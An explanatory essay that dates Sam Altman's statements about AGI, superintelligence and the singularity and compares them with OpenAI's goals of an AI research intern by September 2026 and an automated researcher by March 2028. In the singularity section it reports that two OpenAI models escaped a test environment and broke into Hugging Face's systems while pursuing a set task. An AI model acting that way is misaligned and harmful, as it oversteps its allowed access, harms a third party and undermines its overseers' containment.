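# Altman's 2026 superintelligence forecast compared with OpenAI's earlier milestones

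## The February 2026 forecast and the terms needed to read it

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. He co-founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), while he was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. On 19 February 2026 Altman told an audience in New Delhi that the world might be a couple of years away from early versions of superintelligence, and that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold most of the world's intellectual capacity. Four months earlier, OpenAI had set two goals for automating its own research, one for September 2026 and one for March 2028. Comparing these dates requires defining the terms first, because some have several meanings and Altman has not always kept to one.

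### Four terms

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this economic standard and still do worse than the best specialists in many fields. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses the term more loosely, to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans. The term now seems to matter less to OpenAI. The new company principles that Altman published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

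Superintelligence, further up the scale, is AI well beyond the best humans across most intellectual work. OpenAI gave its own definition in April 2026, seven weeks after the New Delhi speech, in a policy paper presented on its page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The definition, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026), covers AI that can beat the most intelligent people "even when they are assisted by AI". That condition makes the definition much more demanding, because a mathematician with a strong AI system can do more than the same mathematician alone. A superintelligence in this sense has to beat the pair, which means that the human no longer adds anything useful. Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) left that condition out and reported only that the systems would outperform the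 smartest humans.

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, with limited human input. OpenAI's Codex, which writes and edits software, is an example. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same, with little human work. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, calls the process hypothetical and mentions speculation that it could end in an "intelligence explosion", with AI rapidly outpacing human intelligence. RSI is the usual reason for thinking that automated AI research would bring superintelligence closer, but Altman did not mention RSI or AGI in New Delhi.

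### What Altman said in New Delhi

Altman gave the speech at the India AI Impact Summit, which ran from 16 to 20 February and drew representatives of more than 100 countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a report from DeepLearning.AI. The day before the speech, OpenAI launched "OpenAI for India", a national programme with the Tata Group as its first partner (OpenAI, 2026).

Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) has a complete transcript of the speech, garbled in a few places. A timestamped transcript accompanies the video on Dailymotion, and the two agree word for word on the sentences that matter here. The speech lasted just under eight minutes. The forecast took up about forty seconds near the start, and Altman spent most of the rest on who should control AI, how societies might defend themselves against misuse, and what would happen to jobs.

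Altman said that since his last visit to India, a little over a year earlier, AI systems had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics and deriving new results in theoretical physics. He then said that "on our current trajectory", OpenAI believed the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". If that was right, he said, data centres could contain "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than existed outside them by the end of 2028. He called this "an extraordinary statement to make" and added that "of course we could be wrong", but asked his listeners to consider it seriously.

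Altman then said that a superintelligence, "at some point on its development curve", would run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me", or do better research than the best scientists. That comparison describes a later, undated point on the curve, while his forecast for the next couple of years covered only "early versions". An early version might fall short of both the chief executive and the scientist and still fit his forecast.

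The evidence supports part of Altman's forecast. Going from school problems to research mathematics in about a year is very fast, which is directly relevant to the comparison with scientists but much less so to running a company, where nobody can check a decision the way a mathematician checks a proof. Altman also gave no calculation to get from the mathematics to a date. "On our current trajectory" is an extrapolation, and he did not say which trend he was extending or how much further it must go to reach superintelligence.

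### Two claims with different weaknesses

The first claim is that early superintelligence "may be only a couple of years away." Two years from the speech is about February 2028, though a generous reader could stretch "a couple" into 2029. More importantly, the claim has no test, because Altman did not say what an early version would be able to do and gave no probability. "May" states a possibility, which is weaker than a best guess, so if superintelligence had not arrived by the end of February 2028, that would count against the forecast without strictly refuting it.

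The second claim has a specific deadline, 31 December 2028, but no unit of measurement. It is also conditional on the first, through the words "if we are right". Altman repeated it on 11 March at an infrastructure conference in Washington. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the phrase as "cognitive capacity" instead, compares this with human capacity outside the data centres, and gives late 2028 as a potential date. This version makes clear that the comparison is with people, presumably excluding the AI on their phones, but not how to measure either side.

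Either claim could be true without the other. Data centres could produce more text than humanity does without containing anything superintelligent, and a laboratory could have a superintelligent system but be unable to afford to run more than a few copies of it.

Much of the press conflated them. Deepali (2026), in *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*, kept the hedge in the article, but the headline replaced Altman's loose interval with a fixed year, though one close to the date he implied. CIOL's headline, *100 million users, a 2-year AGI timeline*, used AGI, a lower milestone that Altman had not mentioned. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, quoted both claims but omitted the admission that they could be wrong. He also wrote that an AI better than any chief executive was "not far off", though Altman had given no date for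 it. *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reproduced long stretches of the speech but omitted the sentences in which Altman called the statement extraordinary and possibly mistaken, though it included a later remark that "sometimes our best guesses are wrong".

Other outlets were more accurate. Outlook Business reported the two claims separately and kept the caveat. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026) gives the right interval in its headline but omits the word "early". A reader who saw only "superintelligence by 2028" would think the forecast firmer than it was and would probably not know about the second claim.

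### What it would take to count "intellectual capacity"

A count requires at least four quantities: how many copies of AI systems run at once (N), how fast each one works compared with a person (s), how much an hour of its work is worth compared with an hour of a person's (q), and how many people are in the comparison (P). The second claim comes true when N × s × q is greater than P. Each quantity is hard to determine, and P also depends on which human activity is included.

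Altman had made a similar calculation two months earlier on the *Big Technology* podcast, in a passage quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation*. He counted tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. He assumed that an AI company's best models generate 10 trillion tokens a day and that each of 8 billion people produces about 20,000 a day. Humanity's daily total is then 160 trillion, sixteen times the company's. He expected companies to pass humanity's total, then reach ten times and later a hundred times that amount. He said the human figures were probably "totally wrong" and the comparison "really silly", but that it gave some sense of how much of the planet's "intellectual crunching" happens in brains and how much in machines.

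If this is what he meant in New Delhi, the claim is modest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips (a standard Nvidia processor for AI) in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. That is roughly fourfold growth each year, or sixteenfold over two years. At that rate, a single company would draw level with humanity around the end of 2027, a year ahead of Altman's deadline, even if its models became no more intelligent.

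The human side of that sum covers only what people say and write. Alan D. Thompson (2026), who tracks the output of AI models, made a more careful estimate on the same basis. Studies of daily speech suggest that each person speaks about 13,000 words a day, and he added 3,000 for writing. For 8.3 billion people, this comes to 176 trillion tokens a day. He projected that all AI models together would pass that figure by June 2026. He notes that his count excludes thinking.

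It is odd to measure intellect without counting thought, and counting it changes the answer. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. It also estimates that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that total by the human figure gives about 80 million "digital workers", assuming a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

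Epoch AI doubted that assumption and tried a second method. METR, a research group, measures which software tasks AI systems can complete and how long the same tasks take people. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate from 80 million workers to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining both methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

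The table below extends these rates to all 8.3 billion people. It assumes that AI systems worldwide produced 60 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025, as Thompson's figures imply. In one column, that output grows fourfold a year, matching the growth of OpenAI's computing power. In the other, it grows tenfold a year, as Thompson assumes.

| What counts as one person's day | Humanity's total, tokens a day | AI passes it at fourfold growth | AI passes it at tenfold growth |
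|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and writing (about 21,000 tokens) | 176 trillion | autumn 2026 | mid-2026 |
| Eight hours of thought (240,000) | 2,000 trillion | mid-2028 | mid-2027 |
| Eight hours of work, at GPT-5's lowest token use (800,000) | 6,600 trillion | mid-2029 | early 2028 |
| Eight hours of work, at GPT-5's highest token use (8 million) | 66,000 trillion | early 2031 | early 2029 |

The slower column looks closer to the truth. By Thompson's record, Google announced that it was processing 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, which is growth of about fourfold a year (these totals include tokens read as well as tokens written). In that column, the end of 2028 falls between the second and third rows. Altman would be right with a few months to spare if a model's token is equivalent to a token of human thought, but wrong if the ratio is the one GPT-5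 achieved on METR's tasks. The last two rows assume that later models need as many tokens as GPT-5 did, and a model that needed fewer would bring those dates forward.

Comparing hardware with brains gives an even later date. In Epoch AI's calculation, OpenAI could devote about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day to running its models, and a human brain may perform the equivalent of 10^15 a second, so OpenAI's capacity would match about 100,000 brains. (Epoch AI describes this as roughly 500 times below its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is 70.) Humanity has some 83,000 times as many. OpenAI is only one user of AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the leading developers together probably account for less than half of the world's stock. Even if the world total were twenty times what OpenAI has, humanity would still have about 4,000 times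 as much capacity, and closing that gap at fourfold annual growth would take six years, until 2031. The brain figure is very uncertain.

Headcounts of AI workers need particular care because each analyst defines "worker" differently. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million for early 2026. This is close to Epoch AI's 7 million only by coincidence, since 01.me's figure covers the whole world and Epoch AI's covers a single company. 01.me also assumes that each digital employee works a 40-hour week. Software can run all 168 hours of the week, and if a worker were defined that way, about a quarter as many would produce the same output.

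The hardest term is q, the worth of an hour of AI work. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, to a near doubling of the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. That comparison depends on the assumption of equal productivity. Epoch AI points out that people can do many tasks that current systems cannot do with any amount of computing power, and for those tasks q is zero, however many copies are running. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also acknowledges this unevenness, saying that the company's systems could beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but were still "spikey", with serious weaknesses.

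Adding up also fails at the other extreme. If a system did better research than the best scientists, no number of average researchers would be a fair equivalent, and q would have no sensible value. Altman's condition "if we are right" matters here, because with superintelligence and enough chips to run it widely, the claim about capacity hardly depends on a count. Without superintelligence, the claim depends on how much text the data centres produce and how generously one converts that text into thought.

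## Dating what Altman has said about superintelligence since 2023

Altman had been giving dates for superintelligence for almost three years before he spoke in New Delhi, and he has given more since. These statements come from essays, interviews and podcasts, and their wording varies. Comparing them requires knowing each statement's exact words, the date it was made, what he was predicting, how strongly he committed himself, and the implied date, which is the stated interval added to the date of the statement.

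Altman's statements about superintelligence differ in confidence as well as in date. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), dated 22 May 2023, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was "conceivable" that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. On 11 December 2025, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), a post marking the company's anniversary, "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence." "Almost certain" is a much stronger claim than "conceivable", so he had become far more confident, even though the ten-year date had moved two and a half years later, from May 2033 to December 2035. The 2035 date is an outer limit, and his best guess could have been much earlier.

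| Day and occasion | What he predicted | How strongly | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023, joint post on OpenAI's site | AI above expert level in most domains, as productive as one of the largest corporations | "conceivable" | by May 2033 |
| 23 September 2024, essay on his blog | superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | "possible", "may take longer" | March 2030 (2,000 days) to December 2032 (3,000 days) |
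| January 2025, essay on his blog | OpenAI starts to aim at superintelligence | a statement of intent | none |
| January 2025, interview with Bloomberg | AGI during President Trump's term | "probably" | by 20 January 2029 |
| June 2025, essay on his blog | humanity is "close to building" superintelligence | flat assertion | none |
| Late September 2025, interview with the German newspaper Die Welt | scientific discoveries that people cannot make alone, in "another couple of years" | "very plausible" | about September 2027 |
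| The same interview | models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do" | "very surprised" if not | by 2030 |
| 11 December 2025, anniversary post | superintelligence | "almost certain" | by December 2035 |
| 19 February 2026, speech in New Delhi | "early versions of true superintelligence" | "may" | about February 2028 |
| February/March 2026, profile in Forbes | AGI "basically" built already | taken back as a literal claim | none |
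| 25 July 2026, Relentless podcast | "in the singularity" | flat assertion | already there |
| August 2026, interview with TIME | an internal system he would call AGI | a plain expectation | by 31 December 2026 |
| 6 December 2026, The a16z Show podcast | "on the eve of the singularity" | "I think" | none |

### "A few thousand days"

The phrase "a few thousand days" comes from *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), an essay of 23 September 2024. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) quotes the whole sentence. In it, Altman said it was "possible" that superintelligence would arrive in that time, added that "it may take longer", and was confident only that it would come eventually.

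Counting from the day of the essay, 2,000 days end on 16 March 2030 and 3,000 days on 10 December 2032. Both are reasonable readings of "a few thousand", but others have read it differently. Morris went up to 5,000 days, just under 14 years, which would mean June 2038. VentureBeat converted a single thousand days to 2.7 years and compared that with the five years it said most experts gave. A thousand days would end in June 2027, but "a few thousand" means more than one thousand. Giving the interval in days also makes it sound shorter than "possibly in five and a half to eight years" would.

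Altman gave no criterion for superintelligence in that sentence. VentureBeat explained the term with a phrase from earlier OpenAI statements, AI that is "vastly smarter than humans". The 2023 post had similarly described systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". In December 2024, according to TIME, Altman said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less, and that "a long continuation" would lead from AGI to superintelligence. So in late 2024 he still described superintelligence as well beyond AGI and considerably further off.

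### From no date to "another couple of years"

In the first half of 2025, Altman talked more about superintelligence but said less about when it would arrive. In *Reflections*, an essay from early January, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He named no year for it. He came closest when he wrote that "in the next few years" everyone would see what OpenAI saw, which is a prediction about what people would believe. The change of aim was newsworthy because, as TIME pointed out, OpenAI had until then described its mission as building AGI.

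Later that month, teasing posts by OpenAI employees encouraged rumours that the company had already reached AGI. Altman denied the rumours and told followers to cut their expectations "100x", according to Fortune (2025).

In June Altman went further, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, reported on the essay on 11 June. The essay includes predictions about agents in 2025, new insights in 2026 and robots in 2027, but none about when superintelligence will arrive, so "close" could mean two years or ten. Altman also wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human level AI could go, "but we are about to find out", and he called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of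 recursive self-improvement". These remarks suggest that he thought the process had begun, but they don't indicate how long it would take.

Altman gave a timeframe in September, when Jan Philipp Burgard, editor-in-chief of Die Welt, interviewed him in Berlin. Altman was there to receive the Axel Springer Award, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030*. Burgard asked when exactly there would be a superintelligence smarter than people in every respect. In the transcript on Dailymotion, Altman answered with a less demanding standard. He said GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, was already smarter than he was in many ways but still could not do many things that people find easy. He said that "in another couple of years" it would become "very plausible" for AI to make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would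 "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence".

Burgard then pressed him to name a year. Altman replied that precise dates were difficult, but he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models that did things "that we ourselves cannot do".

The first answer concerns what might be plausible around September 2027, and the second concerns what Altman would expect with high confidence by the end of the decade. The second is less bold than it sounds, because chess programs have long done things that no person can do, and Altman can judge for himself what counts as "extraordinarily capable". Fortune's report of 26 September focused on the 2030 remark, called it his "boldest prediction yet" and presented it in the headline as AI surpassing human intelligence. The bolder remark, about a couple of years, appeared near the end of the article.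 TechSpot reported the 2030 answer as a prediction of AGI by that year, although Burgard had asked about superintelligence.

Altman was also catching up with his competitors. Fortune noted that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, and that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, expected it to pass the smartest human in 2026. Altman's 2030 forecast looked cautious compared with these, while his "couple of years" was similar to them.

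### Dates for AGI

Altman's first date for AGI was 2025, ten years after the company's founding. He later admitted that the date was "totally random", according to NDTV's *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025), a column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion. In 2024 he predicted AGI within five years, which means 2029 at the latest, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would "probably" come during the presidential term about to begin, which ends on 20 January 2029. Olson objected that he admitted to one guess while making another in the same interview, and that the admission made the new guess sound more credible than it deserved. Her objection is fair because he gave no reasons for the new date, though it was consistent with his 2024 prediction.

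The bigger difficulty is what the date refers to. TIME reported that in the same interview Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term". *Altman* (Keegan, 2025) quotes him wondering whether an AGI must match the best people in a field or only the 98th percentile, and how autonomous it must be. He had no precise answers, but thought many people would consider an AI "AGI-ish" if one could hire it as a remote employee and "great software engineer". According to TIME, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly also contained a financial test for AGI, which required a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

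Eight months later, in September 2025, he proposed a much harder test for AGI in a conversation with David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing. They discussed a future GPT-8 that worked out quantum gravity, a theory physicists have sought for decades, and could explain how it had done so. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that both men would accept this as true AGI. A forecast of "AGI" means little until one knows whether the forecaster has in mind a remote software engineer or a system that can solve quantum gravity.

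From December 2025, Altman went back and forth on whether AGI already existed. On the *Big Technology* podcast, he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and said "okay, fine, we built AGIs", according to Windows Central. He then told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it" (*The Alchemist of AI*, 2026). A few days later he took this back, in an exchange reproduced in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He said he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably no big one.

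The correction is more informative than the original remark because in it Altman said what he thought was missing. It also fits what he said at Express Adda, a public conversation in New Delhi held alongside the summit, where he described AGI as feeling "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). A commenter on the newsletter of Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, summarised an Altman interview from about the same time as putting AGI within two years. That is consistent with the Express Adda remark, but a stranger's paraphrase is too weak as evidence to date anything by.

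In August 2026 Altman told TIME, in a passage that Lockwood quotes, that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI but that he expected it to have an internal system it could call AGI by the end of the year. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reports that he expected the coming model, Astra, to be the first to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. The slogan is vaguer than Altman's forecast of a system, and leaves unclear whether OpenAI considers Astra itself to be AGI.

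The August forecast has a firm date, 31 December 2026, but it depends on Altman's own judgment of an internal system. Outsiders could find out whether he calls something AGI, but they could not check whether he is right.

### The singularity

The singularity is even harder to date. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the term, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In 2025 Altman instead described a gradual process in which "wonders become routine". On an episode of the Relentless podcast released on 25 July 2026, he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains this as the point at which AI can improve itself, but quotes no such definition from Altman.

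The podcast came out days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove a singularity, because the models were pursuing a task people had set rather than goals of their own, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's standard is demanding, and Altman's gradual version of the singularity would not require models to meet any part of it. That is also a weakness of Altman's version, since almost any advance could count as a sign that the singularity had begun.

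On 6 December 2026, in an episode of The a16z Show, Altman said that the "SF crowd", meaning people in San Francisco's technology scene, were right "that we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Taken literally, the remark is a step back from his earlier statements that we were past the event horizon (June 2025) and inside the singularity (July 2026). He probably didn't intend it that way. He was using the word to describe a mood, so the remark should not be treated as a dated forecast. Sanders adds that Altman said he could not predict anything about 2029 with confidence, and that he offered no deadline.

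### When the implied date came nearer

The usual comparison is between the 2024 essay and the 2026 speech. The essay implies a date between March 2030 and December 2032, and the speech implies about February 2028, so the forecast seems to have moved between two and nearly five years earlier. The size of the shift is uncertain because "a few thousand" days and "a couple" of years are both vague. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 days and "a couple" means three years, the difference shrinks to thirteen months. If "a few thousand" extends to 5,000 days, as Morris has it, the difference grows to more than ten years.

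The 514 days between the essay and the speech cannot explain the shorter forecast. Someone who had kept to the original date would still have had roughly 1,500 to 2,500 days left, or four to seven years, and would hardly have called that a couple of years.

Altman's estimate moved nearer between September 2024 and September 2025, before the February 2026 speech. He had already said "another couple of years" to Die Welt in September 2025. Counting two years from each statement gives September 2027 and February 2028, which is five months later. The phrase is too loose for five months to mean much, so his estimate probably stayed about the same between the two statements.

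Forecasters had good reasons to revise their estimates that year. OpenAI had moved to what Altman called "the next paradigm", models that reason at length before they answer, and had released GPT-5 by the time of the Berlin interview. Altman told Burgard that he saw no sign of progress slowing. These developments don't establish a particular date, but a forecaster who had followed them could in good faith have shortened an estimate by several years.

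Altman gave the same two-year interval twice, five months apart, which is too little evidence to show that his forecast date keeps moving back. His later statements do not settle the question either. In April 2026 he told Axios that superintelligence was arriving faster than expected, according to Machine Heart's *Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is Near* (2026), but he gave no date. In December, when the two implied dates were about ten and fourteen months away, he neither repeated the interval nor withdrew it.

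The anniversary post falls between the two "couple of years" statements and gives ten years, but one set of beliefs could produce all three. Suppose that in December 2025 a forecaster gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving in each coming year if it had not already arrived. The chance of its arriving would then be 54% by February 2028, 83% by the end of 2030, and 97% by December 2035. That forecaster could reasonably say that superintelligence may be a couple of years away, that its absence after 2030 would be surprising, and that it is almost certain within ten years. Altman has published no such probabilities, and the example shows only that the statements are compatible.

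The 2024 essay does not fit the same yearly chance well. Starting from September 2024, that chance implies an 86% probability of superintelligence by March 2030 and 95% by December 2032. Few people would describe odds like those as "possible" and add that it may take longer. Either Altman became more confident during the following year, or he began using "superintelligence" to mean something easier to achieve.

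### How much of the shift is a change of definition

Altman has used two quite different tests for superintelligence, and at least some of the time he did begin to mean something easier by the word. With Die Welt, he used a discovery test, which an AI passes by finding something that people could not have found alone. The other is a top-job test, which he stated most clearly on the *Big Technology* podcast in December 2025. His "candidate definition" there was a system that does a better job as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, "even with the assistance of AI", as Windows Central quotes him.

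An AI could pass the discovery test with one result in one field, even if people chose the problem and checked the answer. The top-job test requires good judgement across many kinds of decision, over months or years. The clause about assistance, which also appears in OpenAI's April 2026 definition, makes the top-job test even harder.

Altman has given dates mainly for the easier test, discovery. His date for it is about September 2027, and his remarks in December 2026 were still roughly consistent with that. According to Stanciuc, he said on The a16z Show that the "upcoming generation" of models, presumably meaning those of 2027, would use large amounts of computing power to invent things that had been "just impossible to invent or discover before". He has given no date for the top-job test since adopting it, and in New Delhi he placed the comparison with chief executives and scientists at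 an unspecified later point. The closest thing to a date for that test is in the 2023 post, which said it was "conceivable" that AI would be as productive as one of the largest corporations by 2033.

The 2024 essay seems to use the harder test for superintelligence. If the word meant AI vastly smarter than humans there, nothing Altman has said since rules out his original range of 2030 to 2032. He could have held that forecast throughout and just started giving dates for an earlier stage.

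His correction to Forbes supports this reading. In early 2026 he thought AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, yet early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. In December 2024 he had expected a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence. To fit both into two years, OpenAI would have to make all the missing breakthroughs and then get from AGI to superintelligence almost at once. It is more likely that the "early version" of superintelligence he mentioned in New Delhi is not far above AGI. Solving quantum gravity, the example from his conversation with Deutsch, would also pass the discovery test for superintelligence that he gave Die Welt the same month, which shows how much the two terms can overlap.

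There is also evidence that his beliefs changed. According to Tech Newsday, he said at Express Adda that progress inside the leading laboratories was faster than he had anticipated, which would normally lead a forecaster to move some dates earlier. His AGI forecast did move earlier by about two years, from "probably" by January 2029 to an expected internal system by December 2026, although the 2029 date was an outer limit and the 2026 date depends on what he chooses to call AGI.

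A change of definition could therefore account for the whole shift between 2024 and 2026, while the AGI forecasts suggest that a change of belief accounts for at most two years of it. The true division is probably somewhere in between, and Altman could narrow it down by giving a date for the top-job test. He has recently moved further from a single threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 he and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They were treating superintelligence as a matter of degree, and a date for it in that sense must specify how far above people the AI would be.

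## What OpenAI set as goals for September 2026 and March 2028

In October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on a livestream that the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The livestream came between Altman's interview with Die Welt and his speech in New Delhi. These deadlines are much easier to check than "a couple of years", but the requirements for the two systems are less clear because OpenAI has since described each of them in several ways, some much easier to satisfy than others.

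### The livestream of 28 October 2025

OpenAI held the livestream on the day it announced a new corporate structure, but Altman covered research first. A month earlier, in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025) had discussed an automated researcher that could generate ideas with real economic impact. The livestream added dates, which The Decoder, in *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, called the company's first official timeline for AI research.

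In the transcript *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Pachocki presented the goals and Altman then restated them. Pachocki began by saying that superintelligence, meaning systems smarter than all humans in many important respects, was possibly less than a decade away. He measured progress by time horizon, which is how long people need to do the tasks a model can do. He put the current horizon at about five hours because models were matching the best contestants at events such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. He expected the horizon to keep growing rapidly.

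He said OpenAI planned, by September 2026, to have "quite capable AI research interns" that would use a lot of computing power to meaningfully speed up its researchers. He thought this was "actually quite close". By March 2028, the company wanted a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a "fully automated AI researcher".

Altman described the two goals more loosely, as "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" and "a legitimate AI researcher". He pointed out that March 2028 would be about five years after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The livestream took place just past the midpoint of that period.

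Neither man promised to meet the dates. Pachocki said OpenAI "may be quite wrong" about them but used them to plan and organise its work. (The notes in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research* give this as "completely wrong".) Altman called both goals "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." In a post on X about the livestream, he wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail".

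Altman sounded more confident when he turned to data centres. He said OpenAI would need much more capacity than it had ordered if the work Pachocki had described succeeded, "which we think it will". Within the same hour, he also called September 2026 "a realistic shot" at a very important step forward. No single probability fits all these remarks, because "we think it will" commits him to better than even odds and "plausible" does not.

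Some reporters described the goals as forecasts. The Information called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction" and wrote that OpenAI "expects" to have the systems by those dates. A forecast should give the date the forecaster expects, but a research director can reasonably set a goal that the team will probably miss, because an ambitious deadline influences what people work on. If the automated researcher arrived in late 2028, the missed goal would therefore be weak evidence that Pachocki had misjudged how fast AI was improving.

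### Why Altman preferred these goals to a date for AGI

When a viewer asked when AGI would happen, Pachocki said he expected people to look back on these years as the period of transition. He said researchers had once treated chess, Go, fluent language and mathematics as milestones on the way to AGI, and that he now saw each as a rough indication of how many years remained. He added that the milestones were getting closer together.

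Altman said the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it was much more useful to state the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, "and define what that means", than to seek a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

Altman had a good reason to shift from AGI to automating research, since his own tests for AGI that year had ranged from doing a remote software engineer's job to solving quantum gravity. Hundreds of people do research at OpenAI every day, so the company can compare a system's work with theirs, which makes the goal more concrete than either of those tests.

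But nobody on the livestream defined the automated researcher precisely. A "larger" research project could take one person three weeks or a team a year. Pachocki and Altman did not say how often the system had to succeed, how much of a project it could leave to people, or who outside the company would check. OpenAI would judge whether it had met the goal, as it would for Altman's forecast of an internal system that he could call AGI.

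### How OpenAI expected to reach the goals

Pachocki expected progress to come partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. He emphasised "in-context compute", the computing power a model uses while working on a problem rather than during training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With more computing power, it can continue for longer, try other approaches and check its results. Pachocki said people should be willing to use entire data centres for problems as important as scientific breakthroughs, so there were still "orders and orders of magnitude to go".

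Extra thinking time helps a model only if it can keep track of its task and use the time well. Pachocki discussed this problem on the podcast Unsupervised Learning in spring 2026, in an interview reproduced in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said that even when a year-long task has a clear measure of success, what to do on the first day is a very open question. Models therefore have to learn to judge partial progress, which more data centres alone would not achieve. Pachocki described this as a research problem and was optimistic about it.

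In his post on X, Altman wrote that the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the processors used for AI. If he meant chips like the H100, 200,000 of them would have been about 12% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025. He did not explain whether this hardware would run many copies of the intern at once or let a few copies think for a very long time. Many copies would help with routine experiments, but Pachocki had long thinking in mind for breakthroughs.

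Altman said OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of new data centres, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. That is roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. He hoped eventually to build a gigawatt every week and to reduce the cost to about $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life. At that pace, OpenAI would take about seven months to add as much capacity as it had already committed to. He stressed that this was an aspiration and that the company could not yet afford it.

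The $1.4 trillion pays for data centres that have to serve ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products as well as research, and it extends well past the dates of both goals. The total therefore gives little indication of how much computing power the intern or the automated researcher would have.

### The forecast of scientific discoveries

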